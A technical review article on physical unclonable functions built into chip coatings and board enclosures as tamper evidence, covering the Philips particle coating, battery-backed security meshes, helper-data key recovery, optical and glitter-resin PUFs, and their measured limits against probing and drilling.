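# Physical unclonable functions in chip coatings and enclosures as tamper evidence

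## How a physical fingerprint can show that a device was opened

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a physical object whose random manufacturing variation gives a repeatable measurement that nobody can reproduce in a copy. It is called a function because engineers apply a stimulus, such as a voltage or a beam of light, and record the response. The measured values are the object's fingerprint. Most PUFs are part of an ordinary chip and identify it or supply it with a secret key. In a smaller body of work, researchers put the random material around the electronics, as a coating over a chip or a wrapping around a circuit board. Drilling, etching or peeling that material changes the fingerprint, so a later measurement shows the intrusion, even if the device had no power when it happened.

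Tamper-evident protection, such as a wax seal, leaves a detectable trace of intrusion without itself stopping the intruder. Tamper-responsive protection detects the intrusion and acts on it, for example by erasing keys or disabling the device.

### What the material has to do

*Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues, 2006) sets out three requirements for a protective PUF. The paper describes work at Philips on a coating for a single chip, but the requirements apply to any covering. Measurements of the material, destructive or not, must not accurately reveal its composition, so it must, among other things, be opaque. It must also be impossible to copy, and physical damage must change its response significantly.

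The material should be hard to duplicate and hard to model mathematically, even for someone who knows exactly what it contains. An attacker with a model that predicts the readings would not need the object, since they could feed the right numbers to the circuit that expects them. Tuyls and colleagues add that the material must be cheap, easy to measure, and impossible to detach without damaging both itself and the chip. A coating that could be removed intact and put back would be useless as tamper evidence.

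Unlike more familiar PUFs, a PUF used as tamper evidence must have a fingerprint that changes when the object is damaged. An SRAM PUF uses static random-access memory, on-chip memory whose cells settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny mismatches between transistors make most cells settle the same way at every start, and the pattern differs from chip to chip, so it identifies a chip well. But the pattern depends only on those memory cells, so someone can drill into the device a few millimeters away and put a probe on a data line without changing it. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) points out that silicon PUFs in general give no evidence of an attack on other parts of the system and do not protect the power regulators and external memory chips on the same circuit board.

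### The older answer: a mesh and a battery

Banks have long guarded cryptographic keys, such as those that encrypt PINs, in hardware security modules, which are small computers in sealed housings. According to Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, the power for the key memory in early models ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid wiped the keys. Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the casing, so manufacturers set the core in hard epoxy. The epoxy was supposed to be impossible to scrape off without breaking the components, but a patient person with a knife could do it. Manufacturers of high-end products then embedded a sensor in the epoxy. IBM tried loops of fine wire in the mid-1980s and later moved to a membrane printed with conductive ink. Arnold (2020), a member of the IBM team, writes in the mailing-list digest *Tech Digest, Vol 70, Issue 1* that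 the first product with that kind of packaging was the 4755, announced in 1989.

Immler and colleagues had two such modules and described how each works. IBM's 4765 card sits inside an envelope made by the materials company GORE. The envelope is a flexible polymer sheet with four layers of serpentine conductive tracks, covered in opaque resin. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 300 micrometers apart. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' resistance, and cutting a track triggers key erasure. HP's Atalla module is much simpler. Two covers press against the circuit board, and prying them apart opens several electrical contacts. The mesh in the covers is coarse, with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. Ten batteries keep the monitoring running.

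Utimaco's *Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025), which covers a more recent Atalla module, gives the time from detection to complete erasure as less than 500 microseconds. The module erases the most important keys in the first half of that time. Penetration permanently disables the module.

The battery-backed mesh also has a good record against drills and probes, at least at the top of the market. Anderson and a group of students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking IBM's 4758 card and never found a way through the hardware. The successful attacks on the card went through the banking software. The case for replacing the mesh therefore has to rest mainly on its costs.

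A considerable drawback is that the monitoring circuit has to run from the moment the factory arms it until the end of the product's life, including in storage and transit. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost. In the installation manual for the 4769 card, IBM (2021) warns that removing battery power makes the card permanently inoperable. Changing its two coin cells requires first attaching a USB cable for temporary power, and if that cable is loose during the change, the card is destroyed.

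Static memory can hold its contents for several seconds after power loss if it is colder than about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could therefore freeze a module, cut the power, break in and read the memory chips before the keys are lost, so a good module has to treat extreme cold as an attack. IBM's public security policy for its 4770 card (2023) says the card erases its secrets and permanently stops working below about −38 °C or above about +90 °C. Normal shipping can also expose a module to extreme cold. Anderson reports that an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, and some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay no longer worked when they arrived. IBM therefore specifies a thermally insulated box with gel packs for shipping the 4770, and a storage range of +1 °C to +60 °C.

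Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, treat energy use as a basic problem. A circuit that must run on a battery for years can only make measurements that use very little energy, and sensitive measurements of the enclosure use more. The monitoring therefore tends to be crude, detecting little more than whether a track is broken. Obermaier and Immler conclude that more effort should go into enclosures based on tamper-evident PUFs. Supply is another concern. By 2019, Immler and colleagues were describing the once widespread covers and envelopes as discontinued, and they warned of the risk in depending on one specialized manufacturer.

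### No key while the power is off

A device with a PUF enclosure stores no usable key, so it needs no battery to protect one. Each time the device starts, an evaluation circuit inside the enclosure measures the covering and computes the key from the result. The key is lost when the power goes off, leaving only encrypted data in permanent memory. Opening the unpowered device alters the covering enough that the key cannot be recovered, so the scheme does not rely on an erasure circuit working during the attack.

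The design by Immler and colleagues senses capacitance across a fine mesh. Its evaluation circuit first checks for short circuits and broken tracks, then measures the capacitances and derives a key-encryption key, which decrypts the device's other keys and data. If the data decrypts and passes its authentication check, the system starts.

Unlike a battery-backed module, which reacts to tampering within a millisecond at any time, an unpowered PUF enclosure does not react until someone turns the device on. An attacker can therefore work on it for months with X-rays, solvents and practice units. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that they must consider a wider range of physical attacks for this reason. Once the device is running, the key sits in ordinary volatile memory where a probe could reach it, so they keep using the same sensors as an alarm during operation and erase the plaintext data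 if one trips. This makes the enclosure tamper-responsive while the power is on, as well as tamper-evident while it is off. The Philips group relied more on limiting how long the key exists. Their chip builds the key when needed and deletes it afterwards.

### Enrollment and recovery, step by step

No two measurements of a physical object agree exactly, but a cryptographic key is useless if even one bit is wrong. Every PUF that yields a key therefore needs a way to correct for differences between measurements. The manufacturer sets up the key from a first trusted measurement, called enrollment, usually at the factory. The device stores helper data, which lets it reproduce the enrolled key from any later noisy measurement, called a re-measurement. Ideally, the helper data doesn't reveal the key.

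An example with three PUF cells illustrates the method of Tuyls and colleagues. A PUF cell is one independently measured element of the fingerprint. Suppose each cell gives a value between 0 and 4, on a scale stretched so that across many devices the four intervals 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 are equally likely. Quantization sorts each value into one of these intervals. The intervals, numbered 0 to 3, have the two-bit labels 00, 01, 11 and 10. These labels form a Gray code, in which neighboring labels differ in a single bit, so a reading that slips into the next interval produces only one wrong bit.

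| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at enrollment | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Interval | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Shift to the middle of the interval (stored) | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Bits | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| Value at re-measurement | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Value after the stored shift | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Interval | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bits | 00 | 11 | 11 |

At enrollment the cells give the string 001110. The device picks a random key, say the two bits 10, and encodes it with an error-correcting code. The simplest such code repeats each bit three times, which gives 111000. The device compares this with the string from the cells, bit by bit, and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 110110. It stores this result and the three shifts as helper data and discards the key.

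When the device later starts up, it measures the cells again. Cell A has drifted from 0.9 to 1.1, across the boundary between two intervals, but the stored shift of −0.4 brings it to 0.7, which gives the correct value. Cell C has drifted too far for its shift to correct, so one bit is wrong and the string is now 001111. Combining it bitwise with the stored 110110, as before, gives 111001. A majority vote in each group of three turns 111 into 1 and 001 into 0, so the key is again 10.

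Suppose someone drills through the covering over cell A and its value changes to 2.9. The shift brings it to 2.5, which is in interval 2, so its label is 11 instead of 00. The string becomes 111111, the combination gives 001001, and the vote yields 00. The resulting key is wrong and cannot decrypt anything encrypted under the old one.

The helper data can be stored in ordinary readable memory because a shift shows where in its interval a value lay, but not which interval it was. Similarly, the stored string 110110 is compatible with all four possible keys, each paired with a different set of cell readings. According to Tuyls and colleagues, the shifts leak nothing provided that the attacker does not know the statistical distribution of the values better than the manufacturer does. If some intervals are more likely than others, an attacker who knows which ones can make better guesses at the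 key.

The enroller, whom the scheme assumes to be trustworthy, signs the helper data so that the chip can detect changes to them. The enroller also signs the public key that corresponds to the secret key. Each time the chip starts, it checks the signature on the helper data, recovers the secret key, computes the public key from it and checks the result against the second signature. If either check fails, the chip shuts down permanently.

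The example also shows how error correction can hide damage. A hole that pushed cell A up by one interval would have changed only one bit, and the majority vote would have corrected it along with the noise. Pushing the cell up to interval 3 would also have passed, since the labels 00 and 10 differ in only one bit. Real designs use many more cells and stronger codes, but any tolerance that lets the key survive a warm day still hides some damage. Later designs adopted codes meant to distinguish damage from the effects of temperature.

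### A key for the device or a reading for an inspector

The devices described so far measure their own fingerprints, but a person can also use a fingerprint to check whether a device is still in the state in which it left the factory. The inspector keeps the enrolled values, measures again, and compares the two. This check doesn't derive a key, so it doesn't need an error-correcting code to recover every bit. The inspector does need a rule for how much difference is too much. *Enclosure-PUF*, a talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, proposed a check of this general kind for whole computers, based on how radio waves spread inside them.

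When a device derives a key from its fingerprint, the fingerprint has to stay secret, and the covering helps to protect it. Tuyls and colleagues note that capacitances measured from outside the Philips coating differ from those the chip's own sensors record, because the result depends so heavily on where each particle lies in relation to the sensor. This helps protect the key, but it also means that an inspector cannot check the chip's reading with a separate instrument. The inspector can instead send the device a random number and ask for a signature made with the recovered key. A valid signature shows that the covering was close enough to its enrolled state when the device last derived the key, provided that the evaluation circuit is genuine and nobody has extracted the key in the meantime.

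An inspector who reads the fingerprint from outside does not need to trust the device's electronics. But anyone else who gets hold of the object can take the same reading, so the scheme cannot rely on keeping the fingerprint secret. Its security depends on how hard it is to make a copy that gives the same reading. It also depends on protecting the reference values, because an attacker who can replace the inspector's record can replace the covering without being detected. A mismatch does not by itself lock or erase anything, so it has consequences only if someone inspects the device.

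### The accelerator package

The objects in these examples are single chips and cryptographic cards. An accelerator package, which holds an AI chip's compute dies and memory stacks on a common substrate, is built differently. The compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, lie face down, with their transistors and wiring toward the substrate and the bare back of the silicon facing up. Stacks of memory dies stand beside them, and in many designs a thin layer with very fine wiring runs underneath to connect memory and compute. All of this rests on the substrate, a small, dense circuit board about the size of a palm. An array of solder balls on its underside, often several thousand, carries power and signals to the main board. On top, a metal lid or cold plate presses against the silicon through a thin layer of heat-conducting material and removes hundreds of watts to more than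 a kilowatt of heat.

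## A particle-filled coating on the chip: the Philips prototype of 2006

Fingerprint coatings began on smart card chips, which are much smaller than accelerator packages. A smart card is unpowered most of the time, and the relevant standard effectively requires a single component, which rules out a battery. In *Protecting Devices by Active Coating*, Posch (1998) considered the unpowered state the most critical one to defend, because nothing on the card can then react to an attack. Posch proposed keeping the key in the coating.

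Posch wanted to cover the whole chip with a mixture of conductors and insulators so uneven that nobody could reproduce it. Small metal pads on the chip's surface touch the mixture. The chip applies a voltage at some pads, measures what arrives at others, and feeds the results into a hash function, which scrambles them into a key of fixed length. Posch expected two to four bits from each pad, so a chip would need 30 to 80 pads. Even touching the mixture with a probe would distort the readings, so an attacker would have to clear a hole considerably wider than the probe.

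The hash function makes the scheme fragile because changing one input digit changes the output completely, and the design had no error-correcting code to repair the digit first. Posch proposed discarding any reading close to a rounding boundary and storing corrections for different temperature ranges. To account for slow aging, the chip would adjust its test signals over time, which works only if the device never goes unused for very long.

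In a small demonstration, a block of resin stood in for the chip, and the tips of eight thin wires served as pads. Posch covered them with a layer of graphite and paint. Touching the layer with a metal probe changed the resistance between two of the pads by more than 10%. A real chip with a coating of resin, silver and graphite followed, but the paper gives no figures for it. It remained unclear whether a chip could get the same key from such a coating twice.

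### A sprayed layer over comb-shaped sensors

Eight years later, Tuyls and colleagues built a version on working chips that did give repeatable readings, measuring capacitance instead of resistance. They wanted to counter an attack on some smart-card chips, which had a sensor that reported, yes or no, whether the protective coating was still there. With a focused ion beam, which can cut and deposit material at scales below a micrometer, an attacker could strip the coating and rewire the chip so that the answer was always yes. Computing a key from dozens of analog readings avoids this weakness because there is no single yes-or-no signal to forge.

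The Philips coating is mostly aluminophosphate, a very hard and chemically rather inert material, with scattered particles of titanium nitride and titanium dioxide. The titanium nitride absorbs light from infrared to ultraviolet, so the coating hides the circuits below. A manufacturer can simply spray the mixture onto the chip.

Under the coating, the chip's top metal layer contains sensors, each made of two metal combs with interlocking teeth. Each sensor is one PUF cell. When the chip puts a voltage between the combs, part of the electric field arches through the coating from tooth to tooth. The particles affect the field differently from the material around them, so the sensor's capacitance depends on the size, shape and position of the particles there. If the particles are much bigger than the gap between the teeth, the readings will not be random enough. Roy, Klootwijk and colleagues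 (2009), in *Comb Capacitor Structures for On-Chip Physical Uncloneable Function*, note that a standard chip process can form such combs in a single step.

The capacitances are tiny, about 0.18 picofarads on average. To measure one, the chip connects the sensor to an oscillator and counts the clock cycles that pass during 1,024 oscillations. A larger capacitance slows the oscillator and raises the count. Temperature and supply voltage affect the count too, so the chip takes two more counts, one with no sensor connected and one with a fixed reference sensor. It then computes a ratio:

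(sensor count − empty count) ÷ (reference count − empty count)

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the empty count is 1,000, the reference count 1,200 and the sensor count 1,210. The ratio is 210/200, or 1.05. On a warmer day the empty count rises to 1,050 and both capacitances grow by a tenth, so the other two counts become 1,270 and 1,281. The ratio is then 231/220, still 1.05.

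In the experiments, Tuyls and colleagues also subtracted each chip's average reading, because the manufacturing process left some chips with a thicker coating than others. This correction cancels any change that scales all the readings on a chip by the same factor, so the measurement could miss part of the effect if an attacker thinned the whole layer evenly.

### Results from 36 chips

The Philips group measured 36 chips, each with 31 sensors of 120 by 120 micrometers, one of which was the reference. In unitless values derived from the counts, repeated readings of one sensor had a standard deviation of 0.97, and the standard deviation between sensors was 18.8. The differences that the key depends on were therefore about 19 times as large as the noise.

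This margin limits how many intervals the chip can sort readings into. More intervals give more bits but make a reading more likely to slip into the wrong one. Tuyls and colleagues calculated that keeping slips to at most 10% of the sensors required fewer than 8.8 intervals. They used eight, which gives three bits per sensor and 90 bits per chip. With a Gray code, slips in 10% of the 30 sensors produce three wrong bits. This agreed with the measurements, in which strings from the same chip differed in fewer than 4 of the 90 bits. Strings from two different chips differed in half their bits on average, as they should.

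Error correction uses up part of the 90 bits. An ideal code that corrects 4 errors in 90 bits leaves a key of about 66 bits, and one practical code the group mentions turns 63 of the bits into a 45-bit key. For a 128-bit key, the usual target, a chip would need 174 bits from its coating, which would take 58 sensors.

All the chips came from one batch. The group also set the boundaries between intervals using readings from the same 36 chips that it then tested, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. More seriously, the conference paper does not establish that a chip would still produce its key after ten years of heating and cooling, because it has no aging test and leaves its temperature measurements to an extended version.

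### Holes cut with an ion beam

To test the coating as tamper evidence, Tuyls and colleagues attacked it with ion beams. On one chip, they used gallium ions to cut two holes, each 100 by 100 micrometers and about 1.5 micrometers deep, in a coating 6 micrometers thick. Afterwards, 14 of the chip's 90 bits had changed. A code that corrects four errors cannot repair that many, so the key can no longer be recovered.

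The reading on the sensor directly under the beam fell by 40 for a gallium-cut hole of the size just described, and by 28 for an argon-cut hole of the same size. A narrower, deeper hole, 15 by 15 micrometers and 4 micrometers deep, lowered it by 34. All three shifts were well above the noise of about 1. None of the holes went through the coating, so a real attack would have to remove more material at the point of entry.

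The effect of other tools is less certain. Several sensors shifted in the gallium test, and the group explains this by ions that lodged in the coating and altered it beyond the hole. A drill or a laser leaves no ions behind, and the paper reports no tests with either. It also reports no attempt to etch the coating off, although it describes the material as tough and inert.

Hole size also matters, and even the narrow hole was much wider than an ion beam needs to make. It covered about 1.6% of a sensor's area, while a hole one micrometer across would cover less than 0.01%. The chip can detect damage only near a sensor, and its 31 sensors together cover less than half a square millimeter.

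### What a damaged reading gives away

Tuyls and colleagues consider, as a worst case, an attacker who cuts a hole in the coating, switches the chip on, and uses a fine probe to capture the whole reading as the chip tries to rebuild its key. The chip detects that the key is wrong and shuts down permanently, but the attacker now has a copy of the bit string that contains errors and may still be close to the correct one. The attacker can also read the helper data and a signature on the public key from memory, and can use the signature to check guesses without the chip.

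The number of keys left to try depends on three quantities. The first, n, is the number of bits from the coating. The second, χ, is the fraction of those bits that are wrong in the captured reading. The third, τ, is the fraction of errors that the code can correct. The formula also uses the binary entropy function

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which measures how uncertain a bit is if it has probability p of being wrong. It is 0 when p is 0 and reaches 1 when p is one half.

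About 2 to the power n·h(χ) strings differ from the captured one in a fraction χ of their bits. Most of them are impossible. Once combined with the helper data, the right string must be a codeword, meaning one of the valid outputs of the error-correcting code, and with an ideal code only one string in 2 to the power n·h(τ) is a codeword. Dividing the first number by the second gives the paper's formula:

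number of candidate keys ≈ 2^(n × (h(χ) − h(τ)))

For their chips, Tuyls and colleagues give an ordinary error rate α of 1/30 and a correctable fraction τ of 4/90. Damage from the beam adds errors at a rate ε between 8/90 and 14/90, for which they use an average of 11/90. If noise and damage both flip a bit, it returns to its correct value, so the combined error rate is χ = α(1 − ε) + ε(1 − α). With n = 174 and h(4/90) = 0.262, the sum is as follows.

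| | Least damage | Average damage | Most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors added by the beam, ε | 8/90 | 11/90 | 14/90 |
| Combined error rate, χ | 0.116 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| h(χ) | 0.519 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
| h(χ) − h(τ) | 0.256 | 0.341 | 0.415 |
| Multiplied by 174 | 44.6 | 59.3 | 72.1 |
| Candidate keys | about 2⁴⁵ | about 2⁵⁹ | about 2⁷² |

The paper gives 2⁵¹ for the average case, but its inputs give 2⁵⁹, about 300 times as large after allowing for rounding. Either the printed inputs or the printed answer seems to be wrong.

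Both figures are low for a key that was supposed to have 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker with a thousand processors, each testing a billion keys per second, would get through 2⁵¹ candidates in under 40 minutes and the larger number in a little over eight days. Checking guesses against a public key is slower, but a well-funded attacker could still afford it. The same machines would need many billions of years to search for an untouched 128-bit key.

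Tuyls and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an invasive attack reveals only a small amount of information about the key. This seems to conflict with their formula, which implies that the attacker learns more than half of the key. The designer can compensate by adding sensors, because the exponent grows in proportion to n. To leave 2¹²⁸ candidates after average damage, the coating would have to supply about 375 bits, which would take 126 sensors instead of 58. Later researchers turned to wiretap codes, which are designed to keep the key secret from anyone whose reading is noisier than the device's own.

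The table also shows that an attacker gains by doing less damage. If the hole adds errors in only about one bit in 90, χ falls to the level that the code corrects, the exponent is zero, and the chip produces the right key. The lack of tests with very small holes is therefore a serious gap.

Another weakness is that the chip measures the coating only when it needs the key, so a running chip would not detect a hole made after one measurement until the next. Even after the chip deletes the key, data it decrypted with the key may still be in memory. Tuyls and colleagues had found no sign that the measurement circuit leaks its readings through power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions, but they were still investigating. They left open whether the coating could protect the back of a chip, the side that faces up in an accelerator package.

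### The best number of particles

Finer particles can be arranged in more ways, which might make the coating a better fingerprint. In *Information-theoretic analysis of capacitive physical unclonable functions*, Skoric, Maubach and colleagues (2006) calculated how the information in the coating depends on particle size. They replaced the comb with a simpler sensor, two parallel plates with the coating between them. The information grows as the 3/2 power of the logarithm of n, where n is the number of particles that fit in a straight line from one plate to the other.

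Increasing the number of particles in a line from 10 to 100 puts about a thousand times as many particles into the same volume but multiplies the information by only 2.8.

Noise can reverse even this gain. With very many small particles, every sensor has nearly the same mixture above it, so the readings differ too little for the circuit to tell them apart. Skoric and colleagues found that when noise dominates, the number of usable bits falls as n rises. They derived the best value of n from the amount of noise, the shape of the sensor and the dielectric constants of the materials. In theory, each sensor on the Philips chips held 6.6 bits, but because of noise the group used three.

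### Coatings since 2006

Most later work on coatings tries to make the readings vary more. Roy and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2006 prototype, adjusted the coating's composition to spread the capacitance as widely as possible. One of those two, Wolters, also worked on a patent from the chipmaker NXP that uses no particles. In that patent, *Physical Structure for Use in a Physical Unclonable Function*, Roest, Van Leuken-Peters and Wolters (2014) write that the electrical properties of known PUFs vary too little. They found that silicon nitride or silicon oxide grows with a rough surface on lead zirconium titanate, and they use this roughness as the source of randomness. If the structure sits on top of the chip's wiring, damage to the structure can trigger the erasure of data.

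Such a coating is also hard to make both cheap and stable against moisture and temperature, according to *Device and method with physical unclonable function* (Parvarandeh, 2016), a patent held by Maxim Integrated. The patent proposes glass beads one micrometer across in a layer of a material such as epoxy. It describes the materials at length but reports no measurements of their stability.

The most extensive set of measurements comes from the Bundeswehr University Munich. In *Fabrication and Characterization of 2-Bit per Capacitor as Functional Structures*, Biba, Boche and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier coatings because their capacitance varies so little that even a warming instrument can change the bits. They mixed aluminum particles into liquid glass, spun the mixture onto a wafer, baked it and then etched the particles out, which left random holes in a glass layer 200 nanometers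 thick. They covered the glass with aluminum electrodes. Where an electrode reaches into a hole, only a few nanometers of insulator separate it from the silicon, so the capacitance there is much higher.

The capacitances did vary widely on a chip, from 3 to 36 picofarads with silicon dioxide as the thin insulator and from 2 to 98 with titanium dioxide. Biba and colleagues made three wafers with 49 chips each and 195 capacitors per chip, and took two bits from each capacitor. They report an error rate as low as 0.21%. They present two bits per capacitor as a first for coating PUFs, although the Philips group had already extracted three.

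These results provide little evidence about tampering. Biba and colleagues were mainly concerned with counterfeit chips and did not damage any of their structures. They measured the error rates at 25 °C with a laboratory instrument, using one chip for each insulator, and left aging, other temperatures and an on-chip readout circuit to later work. A wide spread in capacitance also doesn't guarantee sensitivity to damage. Based on the dimensions in the paper, a hole 15 micrometers square through an electrode would lower the capacitance by only about 0.04 picofarads where the glass is thick. With a range of 33 picofarads divided into four intervals, such a drop would hardly ever flip a bit.

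Other research uses the chip's ordinary metal as the protective layer, so the factory needs no special material. *An Invasive-Attack-Resistant PUF Based On Switched-Capacitor Circuit* (Wan, He and colleagues, 2015) describes wires that run over the whole chip and connect to capacitors whose slight mismatches supply the key. *A SC PUF Standard Cell Used for Key Generation and Anti-Invasive-Attack Protection* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) uses metal blocks as the coating and adds a small one-time programmable memory to each PUF cell.

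Such memory often serves to bypass cells that give unstable readings, which makes the key more reliable. However, *Enhancing the Reliability of SC PUF Through Optimal Capacitor Configuration* (2023) points out that a bypassed cell no longer responds to an attack, so someone could probe or cut through the chip at that spot. It proposes rearranging the four capacitors inside an unstable cell until the cell becomes stable and can stay in use as a sensor.

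Each of these layers protects only one chip, so an attacker can still probe the memory chips beside it, tap the traces between them, or move the coated chip to another board. *A Chip-PCB Hybrid SC PUF Used for Anti-Desoldering and Depackaging-Attack Protection* (2024) describes a way to detect when a chip has been moved. The chip derives its key from small capacitance mismatches in its external connections, including the solder bumps or bonding wires, the package substrate and the traces on the circuit board. Damaging the package or removing the chip from its board changes these capacitances and therefore the key. The design does not cover the board, so an attacker could still reach components that are not on the measured connections.

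## Coverings read with light or terahertz waves

Light can also read a random material. Small particles or flaws in a clear substance scatter the light passing through it, and a camera records the combined scattered light. The image depends on the positions of all the particles at once, so it is hard to build a second object that produces the same image. If the light comes from a laser, waves that arrive by different paths also strengthen or cancel one another, producing a grainy pattern called speckle. Shifting a particle by less than a thousandth of a millimeter can change this pattern.

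A tamper-evident covering should react only to probing, but changes in temperature also shift the particles. In *Robust optical physical unclonable function using disordered photonic integrated circuits*, Tarik, Famili and colleagues (2020) call speckle-based PUFs notoriously sensitive to both probing and the environment.

### A sheet of plastic over the circuit board

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Defense, developed an optical covering for finished circuit boards. In *Secure Embedded Systems*, Vai, Whelihan and colleagues (2016) use the example of a small surveillance drone, which may well fall into enemy hands. The designers add one or more LEDs and an image sensor to the board and coat it with a thin polymer waveguide, a sheet that traps light by reflection much as an optical fiber does.

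In the patent application *Phosphor-Loaded Waveguide* by Geis, Kramer and colleagues (2021), a small angled mirror cut into the sheet turns the LED's light sideways. The sheet's core has a refractive index of 1.59 and the cladding around it has an index of 1.49, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow enough angle reflects completely and stays in the core. An absorbing layer removes the light that starts out in the cladding. The sensor receives light only from the cladding, so any light that reaches it must have struck an irregularity in the core and scattered out.

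A silver coating on the outside keeps steeper rays in the sheet. But according to a companion application, *Waveguide With Dielectric Light Reflectors*, depositing silver in a vacuum is expensive and can harm the components, and plating can lead to corrosion. Silver also absorbs 2 to 3% of the light at each reflection, so at most two-thirds is left after 20 reflections. The application instead proposes a layer of silicone rubber, which reflects the shallow rays without loss.

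When the board powers up, a security coprocessor keeps the main processor from running, reads the image sensor and derives a key from the image. It corrects for noise with fuzzy extraction, the general name for helper-data methods like the one described earlier. The coprocessor uses the key to decrypt the startup firmware, then releases the main processor and decrypts the operating system and applications. If the sheet is damaged, the key is wrong and the system does not start. Developers can test their software on an uncoated board and apply the sheet last.

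A probe pushed into the sheet disturbs the silver, scatters light out of the core and casts a shadow. But Geis and colleagues concede that a probe not directly between the LED and the sensor may hardly change the image. To address this, they add a strip of phosphor around the edge of the sheet that turns the LED's blue light red. The probe's shadow stops part of the strip from glowing, so less red light reaches the sensor. The researchers give no measurements of how much this helps.

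The phosphor sheet covers only the top of the board, so an attacker can come from below unless the designer adds a second barrier there. The sensor can also shift slightly against the sheet when the board bends or when the materials expand by different amounts, which moves the image even though nobody has tampered with the board. Vai, Gettings and Geis (2017) list physical stress, temperature, heat dissipation and aging as problems in *Optical physical unclonable function*. They worked on the construction of the waveguide and on cooling the board.

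*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) mentions one optical approach besides the waveguide, a smartcard design that Esbach and colleagues presented in 2012. The design relies on backscatter, light that the random material returns toward its source.

### Thirteen light patterns and a tungsten probe

Spain, Fuller and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory tested their coating against physical damage in *Robust Keys from Physical Unclonable Functions* (2014). They made five boards, each with three LEDs and one image sensor, and treated the pattern from each LED as a separate PUF, which gave 13 valid PUFs. They took 10,000 pictures per LED while the temperature cycled between −10 °C and 50 °C. They then attacked seven of the PUFs by pressing a tungsten probe into the coating and pulling it straight out, and took another 10,000 pictures after each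 attack.

They calculated each picture's distance from a template, the median of the intact pictures. On average, only about half of the intact pictures were closer to the template than every damaged one, and this share varied widely between PUFs. A limit strict enough to reject every damaged picture would therefore also have rejected about half the intact ones, because temperature could alter the picture as much as the probe did.

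Spain and colleagues improved this with software. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, looks for combinations of measurements in which the averages of two groups lie far apart compared with the scatter inside each group. It can fail here because different attacks may push a measurement in opposite directions, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Measurement 1 | Measurement 2 |
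|---|---|---|
| Variance of intact readings | 1 | 16 |
| Two damaged readings, relative to the intact average | +5 and −5 | +8 and +8 |
| Average of the damaged readings | 0 | +8 |
| Average squared distance of the damaged readings | 25 | 64 |
| Squared distance ÷ intact variance | 25 | 4 |

The standard method would discard measurement 1, since the damaged readings average out to zero. Yet it is the better detector, because both attacks moved it far outside its normal range. The variant by Spain and colleagues uses the last row. In matrix form, it looks for directions w that make the ratio

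wᵀDw ÷ wᵀVw

as large as possible, where V describes how intact pictures scatter around their own average and D describes how far damaged pictures lie from that same average. They fed in 2,500 values per picture and kept 60 combinations, enough to leave some randomness for a key. With suitable inputs, such as the raw pixels, nearly 100% of intact pictures were now closer to the template than any damaged one.

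The test was easier than it looks because the test pictures, though new, showed the same seven instances of damage that the software had trained on. Spain and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough validation would need different PUFs. Without one, it is unclear whether the software would notice a probe in a new place on a new board. They also built only two of the PUFs identically, so the experiment cannot show that manufacturing variation alone makes each board unique.

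### A camera inside glitter-filled resin

*Glitter PUF* (Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology, describes a prototype that fills the whole space above the board with transparent resin mixed with glitter, instead of laying a sheet over the board. The resin covers a wide-angle camera in the middle of the board and five LEDs around it, and a light-tight box encloses everything. The camera photographs the glitter from inside, and the device turns the picture into a key.

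The glitter blocks much of the light, so most LED settings needed exposures of 40 to 55 seconds. Each reading is the average of 20 pictures, which takes 15 minutes at 45 seconds per picture. The group accepts this for a prototype but not for a product.

The group put the prototype through 23 temperature cycles between −10 °C and 60 °C to find out which parts of the picture stay the same. The picture changed at first and then settled, so Moeskops and colleagues recommend enrolling a device only after such cycling. They keep the most stable fifth of the picture, sort the brightness values into intervals with stored offsets, and divide the result into about 540,000 groups of three pixels. The key is a hash of all the groups, so, as in Posch's design, a single wrong value from damage or noise produces the wrong key. With some settings, a few groups failed during the temperature cycles, so an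 untouched device would have lost its key.

The group physically drilled into the resin with seven drills in ascending order, from 0.1 mm to 3 mm, and took pictures when a hole was halfway through and when it was complete. Even after the 2 mm drill, one side of the picture had hardly changed, although the group had hoped that every piece of glitter would influence every pixel.

The results of Moeskops and colleagues make it doubtful that their PUF can detect a 0.1 mm hole, as they conclude. After that hole was drilled, only a small fraction of the groups still gave the right value, but they also note that a picture from before the drilling matched the reference about equally badly. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to have had another cause, perhaps drift since enrollment. In a setting with narrower intervals, the number of correct groups began to fall sharply only at about 1 mm, which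 is a more believable estimate of what the prototype can detect.

### Gold particles under a microscope

An inspector measures the remaining designs with an instrument. In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (2024), Wilson, Chen and colleagues at Purdue University proposed marking chip packages with randomly scattered gold particles. They made simpler samples by letting a drop of water containing particles 75 nanometers across dry on a piece of silicon. Under a dark-field microscope, which collects only scattered light, the particles appear as bright spots.

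A program locates the spots, estimates their sizes and lists the distance between every pair. The 56 largest spots give 1,540 distances, which stay the same if the inspector turns or shifts the sample. The inspector compares the list with one recorded at enrollment.

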